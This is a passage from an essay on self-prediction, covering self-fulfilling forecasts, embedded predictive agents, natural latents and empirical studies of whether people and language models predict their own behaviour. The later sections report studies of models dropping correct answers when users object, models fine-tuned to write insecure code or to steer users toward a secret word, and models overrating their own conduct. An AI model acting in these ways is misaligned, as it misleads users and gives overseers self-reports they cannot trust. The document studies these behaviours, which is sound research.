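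All three forecasts would be correct, so she needs another way to choose among them. If she wants to minimise squared error, she will reject 0.5, which leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, but she will have no preference between 0 and 1. One of these makes the categories fail and the other makes them hold, which matters to the firm. Choosing between them is therefore as much a decision about how the firm should behave as a forecast.

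Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine trained only to predict accurately, and its makers' worry that its forecasts will start to shape the world. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether such a machine would need to recognise itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a later forum post, describes three ways a predictor could reach a fixed point without recognising itself.

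A system can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast if it believes that some predictor, perhaps another machine, is always right. The system imagines a future in which that predictor makes a forecast and people respond. If the forecast turns out false, the system revises the story until the forecast and the outcome agree. In reply to a commenter, the post's author conceded that this might not happen, because changing the forecast might make the rest of the story less plausible. The author still expected a good search to end at such a fixed point, since a consistent story is among the most plausible.

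A second way is through nested simulation. A predictor that underestimates its own computing power might simulate a smaller version of itself, which simulates a smaller one still, until the smallest crashes. The next one up forecasts how people will react to a crash, the one above forecasts how they will react to that forecast, and so on. According to the post, each layer comes one step closer to a fixed point. This holds for the reaction 0.9 − 0.6p, where each layer corresponds to one of the director's revisions. With the reaction 1 − p, however, the forecasts would alternate between two values, and the final forecast would depend on whether the number of layers was odd or even.

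Repeated use can have the same effect. If people keep asking the same question and the predictor takes its last answer into account each time, the answers may eventually stop changing. Two predictors that have no information about themselves could also reach a fixed point together if each receives the other's forecast.

Whether a machine learns to look for fixed points also depends on its training. Training favours methods that make forecasts come true if the forecasts affect the outcomes used to score them, but not if all the training data come from events the machine couldn't influence.

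To avoid unwanted self-fulfilling forecasts, the post suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. People who dislike the answer could then ask what would happen if they took a particular action. The first question removes the feedback, but its answer describes a world where nobody acts on the forecast. For example, it would show that inflation is a good guide to unemployment while nobody exploits the pattern, which doesn't help a government that plans to exploit it. The second question is more useful, but its answer may be misleading if people would take the action mainly because of something they learned from the predictor.

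### Agents that also predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines reflective reasoning with learning. It modifies AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment as something separate from itself. The new agents weigh possible universes that include both the agent and its surroundings. Each universe is a program that produces the agent's actions and observations in a single sequence, so the agent learns about its own behaviour the same way it learns about everything else.

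The agent's forecasts come from a weighted mixture of these programs. The programs must be able to consult the forecasts, because some universes contain agents that use them. The paper therefore defines an oracle that answers questions such as "Is the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?", and proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. As in *Reflective Oracles*, the answer may be random when the probability is exactly p. In any universe whose program belongs to the mixture, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

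This oracle ignores runs that never produce another bit, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them to one output or another. The tradeoff is that programs may make only a limited number of queries for each bit they produce, and all agents must start with the same prior weights. In an online discussion of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Wyeth described the approach as halfway between logical induction and learning with a reflective oracle.

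The convergence theorem is about forecasting values, not about forecasting whether a description will hold. An agent could forecast its own actions almost perfectly without having tested whether a description of itself would hold if it behaved differently.

The paper's "dogmatic beliefs" are an extreme example. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with very low rewards. It therefore never departs, and never finds out whether the belief is true. The paper proves that for any deterministic way of behaving in any deterministic environment, some beliefs make that behaviour the agent's best choice. Similarly, a firm convinced that borrowing would ruin it will never borrow. Its description of itself as cautious with debt will always be accurate, but its reason for caution may be wrong.

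Converging forecasts don't guarantee good decisions either. The paper constructs an environment in which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never comes to act as its own beliefs recommend. This disproved an earlier conjecture that such failures occur only in exotic cases. Agents whose planning horizon grows without limit avoid the problem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes other limits. Its agents are not computable, and any practical approximation would probably lack an exact description of the true universe among its hypotheses. All the agents must also use the same oracle, so they agree about one another because they share answers that were, in effect, worked out beforehand. The shared oracle also determines which fixed point they use. The paper leaves open whether a given set of prior weights has only one consistent oracle. If there are several,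 agents with different oracles might disagree about what each of them will do.

Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, criticises the prior weights. Like AIXI, the new agents can favour universes with shorter programs, but program length depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which universe the agent considers most likely. Bennett prefers a rule that chooses the hypothesis compatible with the most possible continuations. In simulated tasks, this rule and the preference for short descriptions chose differently about 31 per cent of the time, and the latter did much worse. However, Bennett is arguing for his own theory, and one of the two sets of tasks treated all continuations as equally likely, a condition under which his rule is provably the best. His rule also counts continuations within a chosen vocabulary, so it still depends partly on the choice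 of representation.

The objection has little force against the long-run forecasts, because they converge for any prior that gives every universe in the class some weight. It matters more for decisions and for forecasts over a limited time. The environment in which the fixed-horizon planners fail depends on a particular choice of programming language, and an unlucky choice might also give too much weight to a dogmatic belief.

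Bennett also argues that self-prediction isn't enough, because an agent must distinguish what it has brought about from what it has only observed. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* record which parts of the sequence are their own actions, but they treat a possible action as evidence about which universe they are in, not as an intervention from outside. The paper's justification is that an embedded agent's choice is itself part of the universe's evolution. The distinction still matters in the inflation example. Years when inflation happened to be high are poor evidence about what will happen when a government raises it deliberately, unless the agent's model treats the two cases differently.

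Bennett also argues that an agent can sometimes make a forecast about itself more credible by limiting what it can do later. He simulated a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. In the basic version, promises that didn't reduce the promiser's payoff never produced trust. When the other player could give up some of its payoff to remove its own option of cheating, trust followed in 44 per cent of one-round games and 95 per cent of five-round games. A firm can similarly sign a loan agreement that limits its borrowing, so that its forecast that it will be cautious with debt rests on the terms of the agreement as well as on its record.

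## Whether the system or the predictor determines which coarse-grainings matter

A finance director may correctly predict that "within budget" and "over budget" will still be closed categories next year, even if nobody in the firm uses them by then. A forecast of validity, as defined so far, doesn't cover whether categories will stay in use. Whether she should also forecast their use depends on what makes one coarse-graining better than another, which could be the system's own dynamics or the needs and abilities of whoever is predicting it.

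### The case for the system

Whether a coarse-graining is closed depends on the system's rule, not on anyone's preferences. In the three-bit system, only 18 of the 127 two-cell coarse-grainings are closed, and the one that describes the system by A alone is not among them. Two people who disagree about whether a coarse-graining is closed can settle it by checking the rule's table.

Shalizi and Moore make a similar point about heat. An ice cube melts whatever anyone knows about it, so at least some large-scale variables must describe the ice itself. Some physicists hold instead that entropy only measures an observer's ignorance of the molecules. Taken literally, that view has the absurd implication that whether the ice melts depends on how ignorant the observer is.

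But the dynamics usually allow several descriptions. The budget example has three closed partitions out of five, and one cellular automaton can have several valid projections. Hoel tried to rank such descriptions by the dynamics alone, but the ranking depended on the measure used. The system's rule excludes most coarse-grainings but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to use.

### The case for the predictor

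In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014) object that earlier work tested whether a coarse-graining was valid without asking what it was for. In their framework, a scientist first chooses an observable to predict, a measure of how bad each error is, and a weight for each future moment. The scientist then looks for three maps: one that compresses the microstate into a macrostate, one that moves the macrostate forward in time, and one that turns the macrostate into a prediction of the observable.

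Their example is a flock of 1,000 birds, whose microstate has 6,000 numbers: three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. Someone who wants to predict only the flock's centre may need just 15 numbers: three for the centre, three for the flock's total momentum and nine for its rough shape. This works if those 15 numbers are enough to predict their own future values.

The simplest score in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* adds two costs:

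K = κ × (computing cost) + α × (average error).

The best description has the lowest K. The weights κ and α represent how much the scientist wants to avoid computation and error, respectively. Computation here includes measuring the starting macrostate.

Suppose a firm wants to forecast its total spending. It can model every department or only the total. Each £1,000 of error costs the firm £100 in unnecessary borrowing.

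| Description | Computing time | Average error | K at £100 an hour | K at £50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending of every department | 50 hours | £10,000 | £6,000 | £3,500 |
| Total spending only | 5 hours | £40,000 | £4,500 | £4,250 |

When computing costs £100 an hour, the firm should model only the total. At £50 an hour it should model the departments. The choice switches at about £67, although the firm's spending hasn't changed. Higher error costs can also reverse the choice. If each £1,000 of error cost £200 and computing still cost £100 an hour, computing and errors together would cost £7,000 with the departmental model and £8,500 with the total-only model.

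Both terms are necessary. Maximizing accuracy alone would lead to no compression at all, as *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) points out in a later use of the framework. Minimizing computation alone would put every state in a single cell.

Which coarse-grainings matter also depends on the observable being predicted. Wolpert and colleagues use the example of predicting an economy's total output. Describing the economy by the state of each firm may work well, or it may work badly because output depends on groups of people spread across several firms. Similarly, a firm's departments may be the wrong units for predicting the firm, even if they look natural on its organisation chart.

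This is a good argument that the system doesn't determine the ranking alone, but neither does the predictor. The predictor can choose the observable and the weights, but the size of the error depends on how the system behaves. Wolpert and colleagues expect many good descriptions to be nearly closed, because otherwise the predictor would have to keep going back to the microstate for corrections, but they don't require closure.

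K also leaves out the work of finding a description, although it counts the work of running one. The search can be very hard, since no general method can calculate even the least computation a given map requires. A predictor inside the system has to search with the same limited memory and time that it uses for everything else.

### Three intermediate views

In Shalizi and Moore's account, an observer chooses which variables to measure and predict, and the system then determines the best description. They show that for each choice of variables, there is exactly one coarsest description that keeps those variables and also predicts its own future as well as possible. The three-bit system is a simple example, if we require the description to work from any starting microstate.

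| Question | What a closed description must track | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Are A and B equal? | Only whether they are equal | 2 |
| What is the value of A? | A and B | 4 |
| What is the value of P? | A, B and P | 8 |

P's next value is A's present value, and A's next value is B's present value, so an observer who cares about P has to track everything. The observer chose the question, but the system determined how much detail was needed to answer it. In their words, "Nature has no preferred questions". On this view, a fluid can be described both by its density at every point and by its overall temperature and pressure, because the two descriptions answer different questions.

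They also suggest comparing levels without mentioning a purpose, by asking what share of the information in a description helps predict its future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87 per cent) help predict the energy a millisecond later. For the microstate, the share is about half, even over a nanosecond. But the observer still chooses the time step, which affects the share. For example, measuring the pressure of a litre of gas does not help predict its pressure a year later.

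Daniel Dennett took a different middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found that description. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white. A short rule describes the clean picture. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, the rule plus a list of about nine exceptions, at roughly ten bits each, is still far shorter than 900 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the picture is random and no longer contains the pattern.

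For Dennett, the data determine which patterns exist, but several may exist at once. One person may use a simple rule and tolerate many exceptions, while another uses a complicated rule with few. Both could make money by betting on their predictions, and Dennett thought no further fact would make one of them right. He applied this to beliefs and desires, which he regarded as a very compressed description of what people do. A person who predicts her own conduct from her patience is using a real pattern in this sense if the description leaves out enough detail to make up for its errors.

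Dennett's test is weaker than closure, however, because it requires only that a pattern compress some data, and a pattern in past data may not last. The old relationship between inflation and unemployment compressed the records well until governments relied on it.

In *Observer Theory*, Wolfram puts more weight on the observer. He defines observing as treating many different states as equivalent. A piston does this to a gas because it moves as one solid object, adding up the impacts of countless molecules into a single force. People can't follow the molecules, so they call the detailed motion random and describe the gas by a few simple laws. Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility means no shortcut works for everything, but that there are always "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and that observers rely on these.

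His boldest claim is that the main laws of twentieth-century physics follow from two features of observers, their limited computing power and their belief that they persist through time. That claim depends on his own model of physics. The claim about pockets applies more widely, but it guarantees less than it seems to. For example, rule 110's reduction to rule 0 is a pocket of a kind, but an observer learns almost nothing from it.

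Wolfram adds that observers help create the conditions in which they can predict. For example, people build shelters and avoid places with unpredictable natural forces. Designers can do something similar for a predictor, as the scheduling program's designers did by giving it a fixed rotation of jobs.

### Natural latents

If different predictors choose different descriptions, they may have no way to compare them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one predictor can be sure that it can express its variables in terms of another's. This matters for self-prediction because the second predictor could be the first at a later date.

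A latent variable is one that a predictor uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and thinks every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The two batches are related, because many heads in the first make many heads in the second more likely. A natural latent for the two batches is a variable that meets two conditions:

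- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the variable, one batch gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either batch alone is enough to work out the variable.

The coin's bias meets the first condition exactly, since the flips are independent once Carol knows the bias. It meets the second approximately, because Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from 1,000 flips. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch but leaves the batches slightly dependent, so neither condition then holds exactly. If the coin had either two heads or two tails, both conditions would hold exactly.

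Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. Whether most of the flips were heads is nearly redundant, because Carol can usually tell the majority in the first batch from the second, with only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. But the majority doesn't mediate, because first batches with 900 heads and 600 heads have the same majority and lead to different forecasts for the second. The full record of the first batch does mediate, since it leaves nothing more to learn from that batch, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second.

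The theorem concerns two predictors, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they divide what they observe into the same two parts, that they give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts, and that each has a latent variable that mediates between the parts. Alice can then be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

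If Alice's variable is redundant, each part reveals it, so the parts share that information. All the information they share passes through Bob's variable, which must therefore determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use the whole first part as his variable, or the whole second part. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each part must reveal it, which is the redundancy condition.

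The result still holds under small errors. In Carol's case, it guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But it doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, and often none does. It also doesn't show how to find the translation it guarantees, or how long that translation would take to compute.

The two parts can be the same system at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell describe a process in which one feature almost always persists while everything else gets scrambled. The persistent feature is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states.

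In the three-bit system, suppose a predictor looks at A and B twice, and the number of ticks between looks is equally likely to be odd or even. The number of 1s among A and B is then an exact natural latent. Either look reveals it, and once the predictor knows it, the order of the bits at the first look gives no information about their order at the second. If the predictor has a clock and knows how many ticks have passed, the first look determines the second, so only a variable that fixes both A and B can mediate between the two looks. The natural latent therefore depends on whether the predictor has a clock, even though the bits behave the same way in both cases.

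### Do natural latents depend on the observer?

Wentworth has also proposed the broader natural abstraction hypothesis, that a wide variety of minds will come to use the same high-level concepts. The theorem shows which variables are safe to translate but doesn't prove this hypothesis, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that predictors will tend to use those variables.

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) objected in conversation with Wentworth that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale features of a gas. Pressure would not help someone who wanted to know where one particular molecule would be, and that person might need a completely different grouping of the microstates.

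Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still summarise what such a person could learn. Collisions magnify tiny errors so quickly that, after a while, no realistic measurement of the molecules predicts a molecule's position any better than those three variables do. People can't freely choose which macrostates to track, because their instruments limit which states they can tell apart. Soto pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions then depend on the observer's instruments and possibly on the observer's goals.

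But he expected the dependence to matter less for capable agents. An agent often finds out only later what it needs, like a player who learns the winning conditions halfway through a game. It does better if it tracks variables useful for many purposes and can learn new ones when necessary. Soto found this reasonable but thought the amount of convergence was still an open question.

Wentworth's reply about the molecule seems right to me as far as goals are concerned, because wanting to know where a molecule will be doesn't give you a description that predicts its position.

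 It also concedes the point about instruments, which the clock in the three-bit system illustrates.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum post, tries to isolate the effect of goals by imagining two programs that play a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels, with a cursor that can flip one pixel at a time. Both programs receive the same grid as input, and both have to be short. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. The first program will probably use the categories "top" and "bottom", and the second "rim" and "middle".

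A commenter, apparently Wentworth, replied that a failure to converge because of different goals would count against the hypothesis only if the goals and the environment called for fairly general abilities, which the pixel game doesn't require. The game also can't settle the question because each round starts from a random grid. At the start, no part of the grid carries information about any other, so there is no informative natural latent for the programs to share. The game shows that goals can determine categories where the world provides none, but not that they can make a predictor ignore a natural latent that exists.

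### Forecasting one's own later aims and resources

When a scientist studies a gas, the aims and the computing budget in the formula for K come from outside the gas, but a firm that predicts itself must predict them too. To forecast which description will serve it best next year, it must forecast what it will want to know, what errors will cost, how much computing it can afford, and which descriptions it will have thought of. Wolpert and colleagues expect the best compression to change as a system evolves, even if the aims stay fixed.

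Some of this is ordinary forecasting. If the director thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that computing will cost less than £67 an hour next year, and expects the other figures to stay the same, she should give the departmental model a 70 per cent chance of being the better one. She doesn't need to know the exact price, or what either model will predict. Her forecast may also affect the result, for example if the firm buys faster computers because it expects to use the departmental model.

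Aims are harder to forecast because the firm may not have decided on them yet, but it may have habits that help predict them. Lloyd could have predicted his order at the restaurant from his earlier orders, and a firm that has cared mainly about cash for twenty years will probably still care about it next year. Concepts raise a different problem, because a predictor can't calculate K for a description it hasn't thought of.

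### Popper and MacIntyre on future knowledge

Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and no scientific method can predict how our own knowledge will grow. He based the second premise on his earlier work on predictors that try to forecast their own results. For example, if the director could prove today what next year's research will show about the firm's categories, she would know it today, and next year's research would not discover it.

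The argument allows a predictor to know that a question will be settled without knowing the answer. The director, for example, can know that the auditors will have established by March whether the firm kept to its budget, and she can plan for both results. The argument also applies only to a predictor's own knowledge, so a teacher who already knows why the square root of 2 is not a fraction can predict that a pupil will work it out. Popper could answer by treating everyone in a society as one large predictor, since some discoveries would be new to all of them. That answer works, but individual predictors could still forecast one another's discoveries.

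Not every large-scale variable depends on what people learn. In the three-bit system, for example, whether A and B are equal will stay the same whatever anyone discovers about the system. Popper's conclusion holds for descriptions that depend on new knowledge, and a predictor can sometimes tell which ones do.

Alasdair MacIntyre applied the argument to concepts in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel, so nobody can invent it later. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires the concept.

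One objection is that people can predict an invention by what it will do. The forecaster could have said that someone would find an easier way to move heavy stones, and the tribe could have started clearing paths. Similarly, if the firm replaced its main categories in three of the last ten years, the director might put the chance of another replacement next year at about 30 per cent without knowing what the new categories will be. She could then warn the firm against signing a ten-year contract that depends on the old categories, but she couldn't test the new ones for closure.

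Another objection is that a finite system has only finitely many coarse-grainings, so in a sense no new concept is possible. A program could print all 4,140 coarse-grainings of the three-bit system, including any that someone might later devise. But someone would still have to pick out the useful ones. MacIntyre's problem then becomes a search problem, and for most real systems the list is far too long to go through.

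Neither objection lets a predictor name its later concepts, but it can still learn something about them from the theorem on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check that their concepts will carry over into theories nobody has yet proposed. Suppose the director finds a variable that explains all the dependence between the firm's spring and autumn accounts, and that she can read off from either set. Any later variable that explains the same dependence must determine hers, even if it belongs to a theory that would make no sense to her today. This holds only if the later theory assigns the same joint probabilities to the two sets of accounts as her current one. The guarantee no longer applies if the firm starts to behave differently or learns enough to change those probabilities.

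## Tests of self-prediction in people and language models

Theorems can show that some self-forecasts are impossible, but not how accurate the possible ones are in practice. Psychologists and AI researchers have studied this accuracy by asking people or programs to describe their own behaviour and comparing the descriptions with what they do. Many of these tests also ask an outside predictor to forecast the same behaviour, because a self-forecast may be correct only because the behaviour was easy to predict.

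### People forecasting their own generosity

People typically believe they are more likely than their peers to act generously, which can't be true of everyone. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tested whether people are too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves by comparing both predictions with actual behaviour. Suppose 80 out of 100 students say they would give to a charity, but they expect about 50 of the 100 to give. The students overestimated themselves if 50 give, and underestimated their peers if 80 do. In the experiments, people overestimated their own generosity and predicted other people's more accurately.

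A later review in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports the same pattern for giving to charity, voting and cooperating with another person in an experiment. The review draws on its authors' own studies, so it isn't an independent check.

These results don't show that outsiders can tell individuals apart. If all 50 givers in the example were among the 80 who said they would give, the self-forecasts were too high but still informative, because nobody who said no gave. The forecast that half the group would give was exactly right, but it didn't identify who would give.

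### Language models forecasting their own answers

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large body of it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can predict properties of their own answers. For example, they gave a model the start of a sentence to complete, and in a separate conversation asked it what the second character of its completion would be. They also asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth.

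Binder and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 facts about its own answers. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same kind of facts about the first model, and tested both on types of question they had left out of training.

| Model whose answers are being forecast | Correct forecasts by the model itself | Correct forecasts by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
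| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a third model, without retraining it to forecast its own answers. Its forecasts partly followed the change. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent.

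"Looking Inward" suggests that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why predictions failed for properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, since a model can't work through a whole review before it starts to reply. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared for a more useful question, whether the model would be swayed by hints or by a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

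Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. They compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word should come next, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to those sentences and words. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they found no model for which this was true.

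This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did not train any model to predict itself, and Binder's models also did poorly before training. However, Binder and colleagues' paper, *Looking Inward*, did not control for similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets both results to mean that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of how they reach an answer.

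Later tests also give conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models did no better than when they judged the temperature of other models. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped a separate predictor more than another model's explanations did. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the explanations concern answers the model has already given.

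### Naming a disposition that training produced

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe broader patterns in their own behaviour than the second character of an answer. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without training them to describe it. The models could still describe it, for example by stating that the code they wrote was insecure.

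Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with open models and very little fine-tuning. The share of replies that correctly described the trained behaviour was 100 per cent for a model trained to take financial risks and 85 per cent for one trained to write insecure code. For a game where the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, the share was 66 per cent with one word and 56 per cent with another.

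Some of the questions made this easier, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, which it could answer in one word. The experiment also had no outside predictor to compare against. An outsider who saw a few of the model's risky choices might have described the model equally well.

Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the self-descriptions by adding a single fixed pattern of activity to the network. One change may therefore make the model both choose risky bets and use the word "risk" about itself, without any process observing its choices. Another possibility, which Song and colleagues suggest in their paper on grammar, is that the original training text already linked insecure code with descriptions of it. In either case the self-description would be correct, but the model might keep giving it after it stopped being true.

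### Is the description about the model itself?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of inside and outside predictors. It covers twelve models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, and nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each school or university subject. Each model then forecast its own rates. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

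| Forecast | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model acting as analyst | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
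| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | Nothing from the model | 0.53 |

Information improved the forecasts, but the model's self-forecasts were not clearly better than the general ones, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The largest models also did not forecast themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, although a small improvement remains possible.

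The models might have failed on tests of ability because they behaved almost alike, with only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation specific to a model. But on some tests of whether a model follows rules while using tools, about 97 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so there were individual differences to predict. The models' forecasts of themselves contained a little information that the other models' behaviour lacked, though this may come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

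Models also showed the effect that Epley and Dunning found in people. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some forecasts but also changed the behaviour, so each model's forecasts partly described how it had behaved before fine-tuning. They call this a fixed-point problem, like that of public forecasts that change what they describe. One round of training is not enough to solve it.

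### Tests in which conditions change

A description is valid only if the details it leaves out make no difference. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, test this one detail at a time by asking a model whether an edit to a question would change its answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school arithmetic problem and predicted that a short misleading addition wouldn't change their answers. The addition changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

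If a model's answers change only 5 per cent of the time, it can be right 95 per cent of the time by always forecasting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how much better a model does than such a simple rule. Current models do somewhat better overall, and training improves them further, though apparently not by giving them special access to themselves. Being able to forecast the effect of one edit is a much weaker ability than being able to forecast that no omitted detail will matter.

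*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares models' self-reports with their behaviour, both within the same conversation and across separate ones. Within a conversation, and with a detailed enough questionnaire, the two agreed about as well as people's intentions agree with their actions. Across separate conversations, the agreement vanished for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, but hardly changed for a measure of honesty and a test of implicit associations. The experimenters did not ask the models to predict which self-reports would still match their behaviour in a separate conversation.

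A predictor can also learn to rely on a description that works only in familiar conditions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned copies of ten models to predict how likely each original model was to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.04 when they asked the models without this fine-tuning.

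For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on arithmetic similar to its training questions, and 0.81 on medical topics left out of the training. On the medical topics, they correlated more strongly (0.94) with consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one answer, whether right or wrong. Consistency is a good guide to accuracy where a model is competent, but not where it reliably chooses the same wrong answer, and on many such questions the forecasts were far too high. The copies had probably learned to treat consistent answers as correct, with no warning when that stopped working.

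### What an outsider can infer from past behaviour

Outsiders also have trouble predicting an agent's behaviour when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an outsider can infer about an agent that always chooses what its internal model of the world predicts will work best. The outsider knows the agent's goal and the results of each choice in the old environment, and the agent's model predicts those results correctly. But the outsider can't see the model, and many models would fit the same results.

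The example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the old environment, 40% of patients had blood pressure at a certain level. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure at that level.

| Treatment | Successes among the 40 patients already at that level | Successes the AI might expect if all 100 were at that level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 to 80 |
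| B | 40 | 40 to 100 |

The ranges are wide because nobody has seen how the other 60 patients would respond at the new level. The AI's model might predict that the treatment would work for all of them or for none. Since the ranges overlap, the outsider can't rule out either choice. If 90 of every 100 patients had already been at that level, with the same success rates, the ranges would have been 45 to 55 for A and 90 to 100 for B, and the outsider could be sure that the AI would choose B.

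Watching the agent in more environments narrows the ranges. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the outsider knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, they cannot rule out any choice, however much past behaviour they have seen.

This limit depends on what the predictor has access to, not on whether it is inside the system. An agent could identify the treatment it favoured by consulting its own model of the world, and an outsider could do so by running a working copy of the agent. An agent that knows itself only from its record has no advantage over any other reader of that record. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models that read their own records did worse than the separate analyst.

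### An experiment on forecasts of validity

In almost all these tests, people or models give the value of a variable that the experimenters chose, such as a character, a rate or a treatment. They are seldom asked the separate question of whether a description will remain valid. Suppose a model's tendency to abandon correct answers depends only on whether the user objects. The table shows two hypothetical changes to its working conditions. Half the objecting users claim to be experts.

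| Conditions | Abandons answer when a non-expert objects | Abandons answer when a claimed expert objects | Average | Is "the user objects" still enough to predict the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 30% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| With a search tool | 10% | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| In long conversations | 10% | 50% | 30% | No |

A forecast that the average would stay at 30 per cent would be wrong for the search tool, even though the description still holds there, and exactly right for long conversations, where the description has failed.

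To test forecasts of validity, experimenters could collect about a hundred descriptions of this kind, including some that the model proposed. For each one, they would randomly vary the details it omits, such as the user's expertise, tone and language, and measure how much the results differed. They would keep the descriptions whose results differed by no more than a tolerance set in advance, such as five percentage points.

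They would then tell the model what was about to change and ask for the probability that each description would still pass. A near twin of the model, an unrelated model and a simple rule would answer the same question with the same information. Zeng and colleagues also used a simple rule in their tests; the one here would use only the share of descriptions that survived earlier changes. No predictor would be allowed to run the model under the new conditions, because it would then be measuring the result instead of forecasting it.

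After the change, the experimenters would repeat the measurements and score the probabilities. They would also ask for forecasts of the averages, to see whether predictors that do well on one task also do well on the other. The model would show knowledge of its own large-scale behaviour only if it outscored its near twin, the unrelated model and the rule.

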